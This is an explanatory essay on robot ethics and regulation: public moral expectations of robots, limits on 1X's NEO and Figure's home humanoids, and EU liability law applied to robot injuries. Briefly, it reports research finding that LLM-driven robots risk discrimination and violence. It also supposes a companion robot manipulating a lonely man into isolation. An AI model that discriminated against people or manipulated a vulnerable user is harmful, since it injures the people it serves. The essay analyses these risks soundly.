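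These answers don't fit the idea that people want robots to save as many lives as possible, or that they want robots to stay out of moral decisions altogether. The second idea has some support. In nine studies, Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, found that people disliked machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military, partly because they thought machines lacked a complete mind. But Bigman and Gray asked who should decide, and in the mine and rescue stories the robot has to. A person can consistently say that no robot should choose between swimmers and that a robot forced to choose should save the innocent one.

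A care home could use the finding about medicine more easily than the one about trains, because it supports a simple rule that the robot never forces a dose on anyone. That rule is also easy to defend on other grounds. The finding about drunk swimmers is much harder to use, because a rescue robot would have to work out in seconds who had caused an accident and could easily mistake a victim for a culprit.

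### From what people expect to what a robot should do

Scheutz and Malle plausibly make the modest claim that research into people's moral expectations can inform the functional, moral and legal requirements for robots. A designer who programs the majority's answer into a robot also needs a reason to think that the majority is right or that its preference entitles the designer to do so.

Majorities can be wrong, and the rescue experiments may be an example. Hospital emergency departments treat the most urgent cases first, so a drunk driver with worse injuries goes ahead of the passenger he hurt. Most people who have thought about medical ethics would defend this practice, but a robot that learned from the rescue surveys would not follow it. Relying on majority opinion is more dangerous when the public dislikes a whole group of people. If most residents of a town wanted a shop's robot to follow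 customers with a foreign accent, their support would not justify it.

A designer who trusts the majority still has to decide which of its answers to follow. In Chen and Xie's survey, 89 people said that diverting the train was impermissible but that it should happen. Those answers can be consistent, because someone can think that every option in a tragedy is wrong but one is still the best. The robot, however, must either divert the train or not. The results on blame make the designer's choice harder, since people may call a rescue permissible and then blame the robot that performs it.

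Answers about an imagined train may also be a poor guide to how people would react beside a real one. Chen and Xie acknowledge that text can't reproduce a robot's body, voice or way of moving, all of which affect trust and moral judgment. Someone filling in a form at home is far from the miner, and Kara-Yakoubian (2026) reports in *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* that people who feel physically closer to a potential victim are less willing to sacrifice that person.

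*An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions* took a more realistic approach by having participants talk with a real robot about more ordinary dilemmas, but they were still discussing a decision rather than living with its results. A better test for a care robot would be to ask residents for their views before and after it had reported one of them to a doctor. If they changed their minds, the later answer would deserve more weight.

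There is still a strong case for asking the public. People who will share a ward or a kitchen with a robot bear the risk of its mistakes, so they deserve to be heard even if they aren't experts. The alternatives aren't neutral either. Robot makers are helping to draft China's ethics standard, and a single project ethicist supplied many of the judgments behind the Andersons' work. Komatsu's team adds that people's trust in robots will depend on how they morally judge what the robots do. A hospital that ignored its patients' views might end up with a robot that they refuse to use.

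The possibility of an unjust majority is a reason to limit what the public can decide by vote, but not to exclude the public altogether. Democracies, for example, let voters choose a government but not abolish a minority's rights. A robot's designers could likewise exclude discriminatory rules first, then ask people to choose among the remaining rules, such as those on whether to wake a sleeping patient for a routine dose.

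They could also ask better questions than most experiments do. Participants could be told that a company will install the rule in thousands of robots, hear from nurses and patients, and have the option of answering that no robot should do the job. The results would still need interpretation. For example, an 80% majority against forced medication would be a good reason for a ban. If participants split evenly over the chute, that would be a reason to keep robots out of that decision where possible.

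### How a robot's reply can change the norm

Robots can also shift public norms. Suppose someone asks a household robot to read out a flatmate's private letter, and there are two letters on the table. Some dialogue systems try to clarify an ambiguous request before considering whether it is acceptable, so the robot might ask, "The white one or the blue one?", which could imply that it is willing to read the letter.

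In *Language-Capable Robots May Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (2019), Ryan Jackson and Tom Williams found that a clarifying question like this can give the false impression that the robot is willing to do what the person asked. It can also weaken people's own sense that the act is wrong in that situation, even if the robot never reads the letter or argues that reading it is fine.

Engineers can fix part of the problem by making the robot check whether a request is acceptable before it asks for details. They must also decide how it should refuse. Jackson, Ruchen Wen and Williams argue in *Tact in Noncompliance* (2019) that the force of a refusal should match the seriousness of the request. By that standard, a robot should refuse more firmly when someone wants help hurting a child than when someone wants to skip a queue. In their experiment, badly matched refusals made the robot seem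 too polite, too direct or too harsh, and people liked it less.

A robot maker therefore influences the norms it might later claim to follow. If a company's robots answered millions of improper requests with a helpful question, some owners could come to see those requests as normal. A survey of the owners would then partly measure the effects of the company's earlier choices. This is a reason to record people's views before the robots arrive and to let outsiders examine how the robots refuse requests.

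### Roles instead of universal rules

Qin Zhu, Williams and colleagues see this influence as an opportunity as well as a danger. In *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot* (2020), they argue that a robot should be willing to rebuke someone who makes an unethical request, even if this is impolite. They draw on Confucian ethics, which considers how people develop good character through their relationships. In their view, a robot's rebuke can prompt people to reflect and become better people.

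In Confucian thought, a person's duties depend largely on their roles, such as child, teacher or friend. A designer who followed this approach would ask what a good nurse's assistant or a good tutor does, instead of looking for one rule that fits every robot. If a patient refuses a tablet, a good assistant might ask why and then tell the nurse, while a good companion might listen and leave it to others to report the refusal. The same robot could do both jobs on different days and follow different norms in each.

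The survey answers about medicine fit this approach fairly well. People allowed a robot nurse to disobey an improper order but not to force a patient to take a drug, and a good human assistant would probably keep to the same limits. A universal rule that robots must obey, or must always prevent harm, would give the wrong answer in one of the two cases.

Roles can also preserve old injustices. If designers modelled a household robot on a traditional servant, it might learn never to contradict the head of the family, even when he mistreats someone. Someone must also choose the role, and a company that sells its android as a loving partner has a commercial reason to choose one that keeps the owner attached. In a real home the roles will overlap. A robot might be the grandmother's carer, the child's tutor and the father's property, and each role could require a different response when the grandmother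 asks it not to tell anyone she fell.

A theory of roles can't settle that conflict without further judgments about whose claim is strongest. But it raises questions that the public is better able to answer, because many more people have experience of how a good carer handles a secret, as patients, relatives or nurses, than have had to divert a train.

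## Humanoids in the home: limits set by makers, owners and remote operators

The maker sets a home robot's limits before delivery, and the owner adjusts some of them in an app. With NEO, a home humanoid from the American company 1X, there is also a third party, a 1X employee who sometimes steers the robot from a distance (teleoperation).

1X opened pre-orders for its NEO robot in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report from November 2026, the company began production in California in late April and gave its employees priority for the first robots. It planned to supply some American customers before the end of the year and other countries from 2027. Most of the evidence about NEO's limits therefore comes from 1X and from journalists' short trials, not from families who have lived with the robot.

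### Limits in the body

1X's humanoid NEO is 168 cm tall and weighs 30 kg. The product page, *NEO*, describes a soft polymer lattice around the whole body and covered joints that can't pinch a finger. The motors pull on tendons, which keeps the limbs light and lets them give way when someone pushes them.

The page also lists a head injury criterion below 250. Car-safety engineers use this measure to judge how dangerous a blow to the head is:

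*HIC = (t₂ − t₁) × A^2.5*

Here *A* is the head's average acceleration, in multiples of gravity, between the times *t₁* and *t₂*, in seconds. Engineers choose the pair of times that gives the highest result. A steady 49 g for 15 milliseconds gives about 250. American crash rules allow up to 700 for a dummy of an average man and 390 for a dummy of a one-year-old.

A blow from NEO should therefore be much milder than the worst blow a car maker may allow. But 1X doesn't say how fast the impact was or which part of the robot struck the head, and the measure leaves out other injuries, such as burns or a crushed chest. The company also doesn't guarantee the figure to people who reserve a robot. Its *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) describe the specifications on its site as a general illustration, not a warranty.

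A soft body also leaves much of the robot's behaviour unrestricted. NEO can walk at 1.4 metres per second and run at 6.2, so any rule against running indoors has to be in the software. At a run it carries almost 20 times as much energy into a collision, because energy rises with the square of speed. NEO can also lift 70 kg, more than many adults weigh, so its motors wouldn't prevent it from trying to pick up a frail person.

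The designers also considered how people would react to NEO's shape. Dar Sleeper, who leads product and design at 1X, says in Dezeen's *Inside the company building America's first mail-order servant robot* that a robot's body quickly looks either sexual or frightening. Broad shoulders seem threatening, and a narrow waist looks "a little too sexy". The team chose a genderless figure, which may discourage some ways of treating the robot but doesn't forbid any.

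### Tasks that NEO leaves alone

Bernt Børnich, 1X's founder and chief executive, told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that the company's home robot NEO can't pick up anything hot, sharp or too heavy, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. 1X also blocks cooking entirely at first, according to SMARTmania.

It is unclear whether 1X enforces these limits by leaving knives and hot pans out of NEO's training or by running a program that stops the hand when the cameras detect one. An operator who takes control can ignore what the robot's model has learned, but a program close to the motors would stop the operator too.

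The rule about heat has become harder to interpret. SMARTmania describes demonstrations of a newer AI model in which NEO steams and irons a shirt. 1X may have relaxed the rule, or it may allow an iron in a demonstration but not in a customer's home.

1X introduced this model, the 1X World Model, in January 2026. When someone gives an instruction, the model generates a short video of how the task should look, then converts the video into movements. Because it learned from a huge amount of internet video, it can attempt tasks nobody has shown the robot. It still needs 12 seconds of computing to plan five seconds of movement, and it has trouble with pouring.

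A robot like this needs more explicit prohibitions. A robot that can only fold laundry and fetch bottles is limited by its skills, so nobody can get it to cut a child's hair. If a robot will attempt whatever its owner describes, the maker has to decide whether to allow haircuts. A separate program might help by checking the generated video for danger before the robot moves, much as Google DeepMind's models checked instructions against a constitution. But the robot's hand may not follow the video exactly, and a small error with scissors near an ear could injure the child.

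### When a person takes control

NEO works on its own by default. For a chore it doesn't know, the owner can use what 1X calls Expert Mode:

1. The owner books a time for the session.
2. At that time, the owner admits the operator by voice or through the phone app.
3. The lights around the robot's ears change colour to show that a person is in control.
4. The operator, a 1X employee in the United States, sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head and steers it with a virtual reality headset.
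5. 1X uses the session to train the robot's AI model, so that NEO needs less help with similar chores later.

The owner must consent to every connection and can end a session at any time, according to AiNews.

NEO can be clumsy even when a person controls it. In one early trial for journalists, an operator controlled every movement, and the robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing. It also nearly fell while closing the dishwasher. Road to VR attributes some of this awkwardness to the headset, which doesn't let the operator feel whether a surface is soft or fragile. Such an operator can see that the robot is holding a resident's arm but can't feel how tightly, so the limit on force has to be built into the robot.

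The operator brings moral judgment, so the machine is temporarily under the control of what Moor classifies as a full ethical agent. The operator can see that a child is frightened, or refuse an owner who wants the robot to search a lodger's bag. They may also see things that nobody asked them to judge, such as bruises on a child or illegal drugs on a table. Neither the product page nor the pre-order terms contain a rule for what they should do then. A company that has remote operators control robots in people's homes should write one and tell customers what it is.

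1X promises to blur people in the remote operator's view and to let owners mark rooms that its robot, NEO, may not enter. SMARTmania points out that the operator can still see letters on the table, and that if owners bar NEO from the bathroom, it can't clean there.

The same article recalls that in 2020, development models of iRobot's Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, photographed the homes of testers, who had agreed to data collection. Hired workers in Venezuela labelled the pictures to train an AI, and some of them shared images, including one of a woman on a toilet, in closed social media groups. iRobot and the labelling company called the sharing a breach of contract. The testers' consent had not protected them, because it did not control what the workers did with the pictures.

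### The data that 1X wants

Børnich speaks of a "social contract" with people who buy NEO in 2026, in which they supply data from their homes and the robot improves. "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better," he told the Wall Street Journal. Owners can opt out of sharing, and 1X promises that the robot will still work. Even then, the robot may send some sensor data to the company's servers to complete a task, although 1X says that it doesn't store this data.

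In TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), 1X also says in its published answers to customers that it neither sells the data nor uses it to build profiles of owners. The technology lawyer Kathleen McGee told TechRadar that training a model on someone's data is almost impossible to undo completely. An owner who opts out after a year can stop further use but probably can't withdraw what the model has already learned. McGee also warned that police with a warrant, or hackers, might obtain data that an owner thinks of as private.

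TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers about a robot that learns from data in their homes. Of the 870 who answered, 409 liked the idea of a robot housekeeper but were unsure about the data, 340 called learning from home data awful and a total breach of privacy, and 48 were happy with it. Technology site followers who choose to answer a poll don't represent the public, but 1X will have to persuade people like the 409 who were unsure.

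1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which buyers accept when they pre-order, does not include the promises about the robot's data. It deals mainly with the website and lists contact details, payments and browsing, but not pictures or sound from a robot. 1X reserves the right to change it at any time. The terms of sale may be more specific, but 1X shows them only at purchase. Until then, someone comparing robots has to rely on answers on a web page.

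### Who can change a limit after the sale

1X has said that NEO's abilities will grow with every software update, according to The Robot Report. The same updates can tighten or loosen the robot's limits. The table shows who controls each limit. Where 1X hasn't explained how a limit works, the last column gives the most likely explanation.

| Limit | Who sets it | Who can change it after the sale |
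|---|---|---|
| Soft body, low weight, covered joints | 1X | Nobody at a distance; a repair or alteration could weaken it |
| Speed and force in everyday use | 1X | 1X, by update, up to what the motors allow |
| No cooking; nothing hot, sharp or too heavy | 1X | 1X, by update |
| Rooms that NEO may not enter | The owner | The owner; 1X could alter or remove the setting |
| Blurring of people in the operator's view | 1X | 1X, by update |
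| Whether an operator may connect | The owner, for each session | The owner; 1X controls the software that enforces the choice |
| Use of home data for training | The owner, by opting out | The owner; 1X can rewrite its policy |
| What NEO says | 1X and its model supplier | Both |
| Domestic use only, no resale | 1X, by contract | 1X, for new contracts; changes to old ones depend on their terms |

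1X can affect nearly every row of this table. For instance, an owner's choice to keep the robot out of a bedroom works only while the company's software enforces it. But 1X doesn't control everything. eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* (April 2026) described NEO's AI as a mix of OpenAI's models and 1X's own. If OpenAI replaced a model, NEO might answer a medical question differently even though neither 1X nor the owner chose the change.

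Whether 1X should wait for the owner's consent before installing an update depends on what the update does. 1X should announce an update that lets NEO handle knives and wait for the owner to accept it. But it should correct a dangerous grip without waiting, because the robot could hurt a visitor while the owner ignored the message.

NEO's pre-order terms allow only personal, domestic use, which rules out nursing homes. But they may not stop a daughter from putting a NEO in her frail father's flat, where he faces many of the same risks as a nursing home resident, with no nurse nearby. eWeek reports that 1X hopes to help elderly and disabled people eventually but is still working on such uses.

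The same pre-order terms cap 1X's total liability at the $200 deposit, as far as the law permits. The terms of sale and liability law determine who pays if a delivered robot injures someone, and an injured guest will have signed neither the pre-order terms nor the terms of sale.

### Figure's home robot and the engineer who sued

Figure began testing its third humanoid, Figure 03, in homes in late 2025. Like 1X, the company has built some of the robot's limits into its body. An American product liability lawyer writing on Mondaq describes foam-padded limbs and touch sensors that detect forces as small as three grams.

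In September 2026, Figure published results from 30 homes where its robots had never trained. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and they completed 56% of the trials, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. A model that had not learned from Figure's large dataset of human behaviour completed 9%. The test of skill was demanding because Figure counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task, but the completion rate doesn't measure how safe it was to stand beside the robot while it worked.

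Figure dismissed Robert Gruendel, its head of product safety, in September 2025, and he then sued the company in federal court in California. As Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, Gruendel alleges that he had warned the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He says that one robot malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door.

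Gruendel also alleges that he prepared a safety plan for two prospective investors and told executives not to weaken it. He says the company "gutted" the plan the same month it closed a large investment round, and he believes this could have misled investors and might amount to fraud. He also says that his superiors treated his warnings as obstacles and cited a vague change in business direction as the reason for his dismissal. He wants damages and a jury trial.

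Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance. It calls his allegations falsehoods and says it will discredit them in court. The claims about the skull, the refrigerator and the safety plan are allegations from a lawsuit and not court findings.

Both sides agree that Figure dismissed Gruendel, who was in charge of product safety. Even if the company had good reason to, the dismissal shows that authority lay with the executives, who could remove him, while he could only advise and warn. A company could strengthen its safety chief's position by requiring that person's signature before a robot enters a home, and by letting only the board overrule a refusal. However, an overcautious engineer could then hold up a good product, and a firm must be able to replace someone who does the job badly.

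Outside tests would reduce the reliance on one employee. Figure's customers can't yet rely on ISO's planned standard for balancing robots, which excludes household machines. In the meantime, published measurements help because outsiders can check them. An independent laboratory could buy a NEO and test whether its head injury figure is below 250. When an engineer and his chief executive argue in private, outsiders have only their two accounts to go on.

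### Robots sold as companions

The maker of a home humanoid decides what sort of relationship with the robot to encourage before the owner changes any setting. 1X gave NEO a neutral body and markets it mainly for chores, while UBTech made the opposite choice with its lifelike U1.

HokMind, whose androids also have realistic faces, describes a more modest role for them. Its founder has said that robots can take over monotonous jobs while love remains with humans, according to 72news.ru. This opinion about the future would limit a robot only if the company built it into the product, for instance by training the robot to turn down a declaration of love.

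NEO also blurs the line between helper and companion. 1X advertises a Companion feature with jokes, stories and natural conversation, and NEO retains what it learns about its owner. Someone who lives alone could become attached to such a robot even without silicone skin. China's proposed limits on emotional companionship would suit this case better if they applied to what a robot does in conversation rather than how lifelike it looks. The practical question for owners is whether they can delete what they confided and go back to using the robot as a housekeeper, without also deleting its record of where the plates go. A maker could allow this by storing the two separately and letting the owner delete either one.

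### How a language model treats different people

NEO uses a built-in language model to converse. A model that learns someone's religion, nationality or disability might directly discriminate by treating that person worse because of it. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues tested for this in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) by giving language models tasks that a robot among people would face, such as deciding how close to come to a person, what facial expression to show, whom to rescue and how to help at home. They also tested whether the models could judge if a request was safe in its context.

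Earlier work had found that an existing robotics algorithm identified pictures of Black people as "human" less often than pictures of people of other races. Language models can also produce text that incites violence, harassment and theft, and companies had already begun demonstrating robots run by such models to live audiences. Azeem and colleagues conclude that these robots risk discriminating, acting violently and breaking the law, and that developers urgently need to assess the risks systematically and routinely.

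A household would have trouble noticing this kind of bias. If a robot stops one metre from most guests but two metres from those who wear a headscarf, each guest sees only one distance and has no reason to think it unusual. A tester can look for the bias by giving the robot's language model hundreds of descriptions of guests that differ in a single trait and comparing the answers. The maker is best placed to do this before the sale, and should repeat the test whenever it changes the model.

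Robot planners have changed a lot since 2024, so those experiments aren't conclusive about how a robot sold today would behave. Published safety results for newer planners measure somewhat different things. For example, Google reports how well Gemini Robotics ER 2 follows its content policies, but a planner could speak politely to everyone and still send the robot to help some people last.

### People who didn't choose the robot

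Owners have good reasons to want control. It is their home, they paid for the robot, and they usually know their family better than a company does. If 1X overruled them on every doubtful request, it would be policing private life. But the robot also sees, hears and touches people who had no part in buying it.

The lawyer on Mondaq notes that guests never agreed to anything, yet the robot may record their faces and voices. In Illinois, a company needs informed written consent before it collects biometric data such as face scans, and each violation can cost $1,000 to $5,000. According to TechRadar, this law kept Sony from selling its robot dog Aibo there, because the dog recognised family members' faces. A home humanoid could avoid some of the problem by not identifying strangers unless they ask it to. An owner who wants the robot to greet friends by name could introduce them, and the friends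 could refuse.

Children can't give valid consent. American law requires verifiable consent from a parent before a company collects data online from a child under 13, and Mondaq's lawyer doubts that current technology can consistently meet this requirement in a home. The rule also gives the decision to a parent, who may be the person the child needs privacy from. A mother might reasonably let NEO watch a toddler near the stairs, but if she used it to listen to her fifteen-year-old's phone calls, her consent would protect the company, not the child.

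Remote control by the owner creates a similar problem. 1X lets owners pilot NEO from anywhere with the app and a headset. In Expert Mode, the company's staff need the owner's permission to connect. This protects the owner but not a woman whose husband owns the robot and steers it through the house from his office. The robot's lights should change whenever anyone, including the owner, takes control, and someone in the room should be able to end the session.

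When a robot is bought to help care for someone, it is harder to decide who counts as the owner. Suppose a daughter pays for her father's NEO and holds the account. She wants an operator to look in every afternoon, and he doesn't. If he can decide for himself, the choice should be his, because the operator would be watching him in his own home. A maker could support this by letting one person pay for the robot and another control its privacy and touch settings. If dementia later leaves him unable to decide, whoever has legal authority could take over these settings, but should still have to respect signs of distress.

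The owner should therefore be able to change any setting that affects only their own interests. They can decide when NEO works, how it talks to them, which of their belongings it may move and whether it remembers their conversations. They shouldn't be able to raise the limit on force, hide that a person is controlling the robot or authorise it to touch someone else. Those limits protect other people, so the maker shouldn't let owners change them in the app, and the law should prevent the maker from removing them in a software update.

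Anyone in the home should also be able to stop the robot, including a visitor who has no account. This would sometimes be a nuisance, since a four-year-old might shout "stop" whenever NEO tidied away her toys, and a confused patient might refuse help that he needed. The command could therefore just make the robot let go, move back and ask a responsible adult before continuing. The toys might stay on the floor until evening, but the child would learn that the robot keeps its hands off her when she tells it to.

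## European liability law applied to an injury by a humanoid robot

On 1 June 2026, Children's Day in China, a humanoid robot gave a martial arts show at an amusement park in Urumqi, Xinjiang. It moved forward as it punched and kicked, then spun round and kicked a boy of about six in the stomach, according to 星島頭條's *宇树科技︱机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童* (2026). No barrier separated the robot from the children. The boy's mother said he was not seriously hurt.

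His family said that the park's manager was operating the robot and that staff did nothing to help, according to the Hong Kong news site HK01. This is the best public evidence that someone was controlling the robot, but it comes from one side, and "operating" could mean steering each movement or starting a stored routine. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* identifies the machine as probably a Unitree G1 and lists the cause of the kick as unknown.

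The family went to the police, who closed the matter within days. The park then posted a video of the robot wearing a note that blamed its "master", the legendary martial artist Zhang Sanfeng, according to Taiwan's Liberty Times. The park hung up when a newspaper called, and the city's parks bureau said the person in charge was busy. The reports mention no compensation or official finding.

A similar but better documented accident happened in November 2025, when a Unitree robot at a science museum in Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, and she lost four teeth. An employee of the museum's contractor was operating the robot remotely. The museum said he had misjudged the safe distance. 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026) reports that the family repeatedly asked for his qualifications, his training records and the robot's logs, and received none. The contractor offered 20,000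 yuan on top of medical costs, while the family wanted 150,000 in all. They settled in August 2026 for an undisclosed sum, according to Yangcheng Evening News.

Suppose a robot like the one in Urumqi kicks a boy at a park in the European Union early in 2027 and breaks his rib. Who has to compensate him depends on when the robot reached the market, which country the park is in, and whether the robot did what its operator told it to.

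### Old rules and new rules

The EU has had strict liability for defective products since 1985. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) keeps this principle and extends it to software, including AI systems. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

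The new rules cover products that reach the EU market after that date. Coverage depends on when the particular robot was first on sale, not when it kicks someone or when its maker launched the model. If the park bought its robot in 2025, the old rules apply. Under those rules, software doesn't clearly count as a product, and the boy has no special right to see the maker's evidence. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* points out that an older robot can come under the new rules if someone substantially modifies it after the deadline.

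Most EU governments are late in writing the new Product Liability Directive into national law. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) found that Hungary and Croatia had finished, twelve countries had started, and thirteen, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), so at least three of the 27 countries have finished. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline but had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

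The delay matters because nobody can sue a company under a directive alone. Courts have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive where they can, but they can't rewrite that law. In January 2027, a boy injured in Munich could use the new rules against the robot's maker, while a boy injured in Lyon might still have to rely on the old ones.

### Whom the boy could sue

Under the new directive, the boy could claim against several companies:

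- the robot's manufacturer, which includes a firm that puts its own brand on a machine someone else built;
- the maker of a defective component, including software, that made the robot defective;
- the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative, if the manufacturer is outside the EU, or the company that warehouses and ships the robot if there is neither;
- a firm that substantially modifies the robot without the manufacturer's involvement and then supplies it or puts it to use;
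- a distributor that fails, within a month of his request, to name either a responsible company in the EU or its own supplier.

If more than one company is liable, the injured person can recover the whole sum from any of them, and the companies can then settle their shares among themselves. A family in Munich would probably find it easier to sue an importer in Rotterdam than a manufacturer in Hangzhou, even if they could trace the robot to its maker through an identifier like the one China proposes.

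A company whose AI model plans a humanoid's movements could be liable as a component maker. It could defend itself by proving that the defect came from the robot's design or the robot maker's instructions. But it could not rely on contract terms that make the user responsible for safety, because a contract can't limit what a liable company owes an injured person. For the same reason, a liability cap like the $200 one in 1X's pre-order terms would not apply if a defective NEO injured someone in the EU.

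The park is not on the list because the directive covers those who make and supply products, not those who only use them. It could become liable by modifying the robot. 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) reports that Chinese science museums often order Unitree's machines and have them adapted for shows. A European park could count as the manufacturer of a modified robot if it taught the robot a spinning kick that created a new danger and that the maker had not foreseen in its risk assessment. The maker would remain liable if it had supplied or approved the routine.

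Otherwise the boy's claim against the park depends on national law, and it would be easier to win in Lyon than in Munich. French law generally makes whoever has control of an object liable for the harm it causes, without proof of fault, so the park would have little defence. In Munich, the boy would normally have to show that the park was careless. That should not be hard if the park let a robot practise kicks beside children with no barrier.

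Carelessness is harder to prove when an operator's mistake is a wrong setting or a missed software warning. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 that would have helped people prove such claims, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough. The AI Act regulates AI systems but does not itself give an injured child a claim for damages.

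### Whether a robot that kicks on command is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the robot kicked without a command, the boy would have a strong case, because courts presume a defect when an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use causes the injury.

The case is harder if the manager pressed a button and the robot performed the kick correctly. The maker could compare the robot to a circular saw, which isn't defective merely because it can cut a child, and could add that the manual told operators to keep people away.

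The boy's lawyers would have good replies. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including the foreseeable behaviour of children, and a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A company whose robots are famous for their performances should expect children to crowd round them. A court could decide that the public is entitled to expect a robot with a powerful kick to check that nobody is within reach. A rival's robot with such a check would support the argument, although a better product does not by itself prove a defect.

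The maker of a defective robot is liable in full even when someone else helped cause the injury, so the manager's carelessness would not reduce what the maker owes the boy. The maker could then try to recover part of the money from the park.

Many people who saw the Urumqi video blamed the parents for letting the boy stand so close. On the directive's wording, a careless parent is also a third party, so the maker could not reduce the boy's compensation because of the parent's mistake. The maker could argue that the boy himself was at fault, and national law would determine how much care to expect of a six-year-old.

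### Evidence that the family can demand

The family in Xiangyang asked for logs and training records but had no quick way to force anyone to produce them. Under the new directive, if a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. A video of the kick and a hospital report would probably be enough. The defendant may also have to create documents, such as a readable summary of the robot's log.

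If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. It does the same if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. If the robot's technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court presumes one once the boy shows that it was likely, and he does not have to explain how the AI works. Eversheds Sutherland notes that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from this test, which makes it easier to meet. In every case, the maker can try to prove that the robot was not defective.

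The park may hold the most useful evidence, such as who was using the remote and what training they had, but it isn't a defendant if the boy sues only the maker. Germany's parliament therefore let courts order third parties, as well as defendants, to disclose evidence. If a third party refuses, the court does not presume a defect. That seems fair to the maker, since it can't force the park to cooperate.

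An order to disclose a robot's log is of little use if the robot didn't keep one. Winfield proposes a secure event recorder for social robots, which would make such orders much more useful.

### Updates and learning after the sale

Under the 1985 rules, a maker can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. The new directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, and that cause is within the maker's control. A maker keeps control for as long as it can send updates. If a software update lengthened the robot's kick and the robot then hurt someone, the maker could not escape liability by showing that the robot was safe when it left the factory.

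The directive's preamble likewise states that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". The maker of a robot that learns from its owner therefore can't defend itself merely by saying that nobody programmed the harmful act.

The maker can still avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control, though countries may remove this defence for certain products. It is also not liable for the lack of an update that it supplied but the owner did not install. Most claims expire ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.

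The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm, which brings part of a robot's moral conduct under liability law. If a companion robot pleaded with a lonely man not to see his friends and he developed clinical depression, he could argue that the robot was defective. He would have to show that the robot had caused the illness, and there is no established standard for how much emotional pressure the public should expect from such a machine.

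Privacy violations and discrimination do not count as damage under the directive, so other laws have to deal with them. If a robot filmed a guest in the bathroom, its maker would not be liable under the directive unless someone also suffered a recognised injury.

### Rules that apply before the sale

Liability law compensates people after an injury, while other EU laws are meant to prevent injuries. Mondaq's *Navigating the Evolving Product Liability Landscape* contrasts liability law with one of these, the General Product Safety Regulation, which has covered most consumer products since December 2024. Two others contain more specific rules for robots.

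The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It requires makers to address the danger of contact with moving parts and the psychological stress people may feel when sharing a space with a machine. Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, which roughly means that they keep learning, must not act outside their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at any time. If software makes safety decisions, the maker must enable the machine to record data about them and keep the data for a year. Records of safety software versions must be kept for five years. If a machine-learning system performs a safety function, an independent body must assess it before sale.

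These rules would have been relevant in Urumqi, where the robot kept advancing towards its audience. They would require the maker of a learning robot to define the space where it may move, but they don't set how far away children at a park should stand. The regulation also excludes equipment made specifically for fairgrounds and amusement parks. It should still cover a general-purpose humanoid used by a park, but the maker of a robot built only for park shows could argue that it is exempt.

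The regulation's ergonomics rules come closest to governing manners. Where relevant, makers must design learning machines to respond to people appropriately, in words, gestures or facial expressions, and to tell operators what they are about to do and why. A robot that announces and explains a kick beforehand could meet these requirements. The regulation sets no general rule on lying, flattery or emotional dependence.

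Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm, if they do so through manipulative or deceptive techniques or by exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since February 2025. They would probably cover a robot that frightened a confused widow into giving away her savings, but not one that made her feel slightly guilty for going to bed, because the harm has to be significant.

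Article 50 of the EU AI Act, in force since August 2026, requires providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It would be obvious with most humanoids, but perhaps not with a realistic android, or when a robot speaks to someone in another room. China's proposed standard would require repeated reminders. Article 50 does not, so it depends on people remembering that they are dealing with an AI.

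In 2026 the EU also postponed the AI Act's detailed duties for high-risk systems, which now start in August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The table shows how far each set of rules covers a robot's moral conduct.

| Rules | Start | Physical safety | Moral conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Products sold after 9 December 2026 | Yes | Only if it causes damage such as a diagnosed illness |
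| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Yes | Psychological stress and clear communication |
| AI Act, Article 5 | February 2025 | Only where manipulation leads to injury | Harmful manipulation and exploitation |
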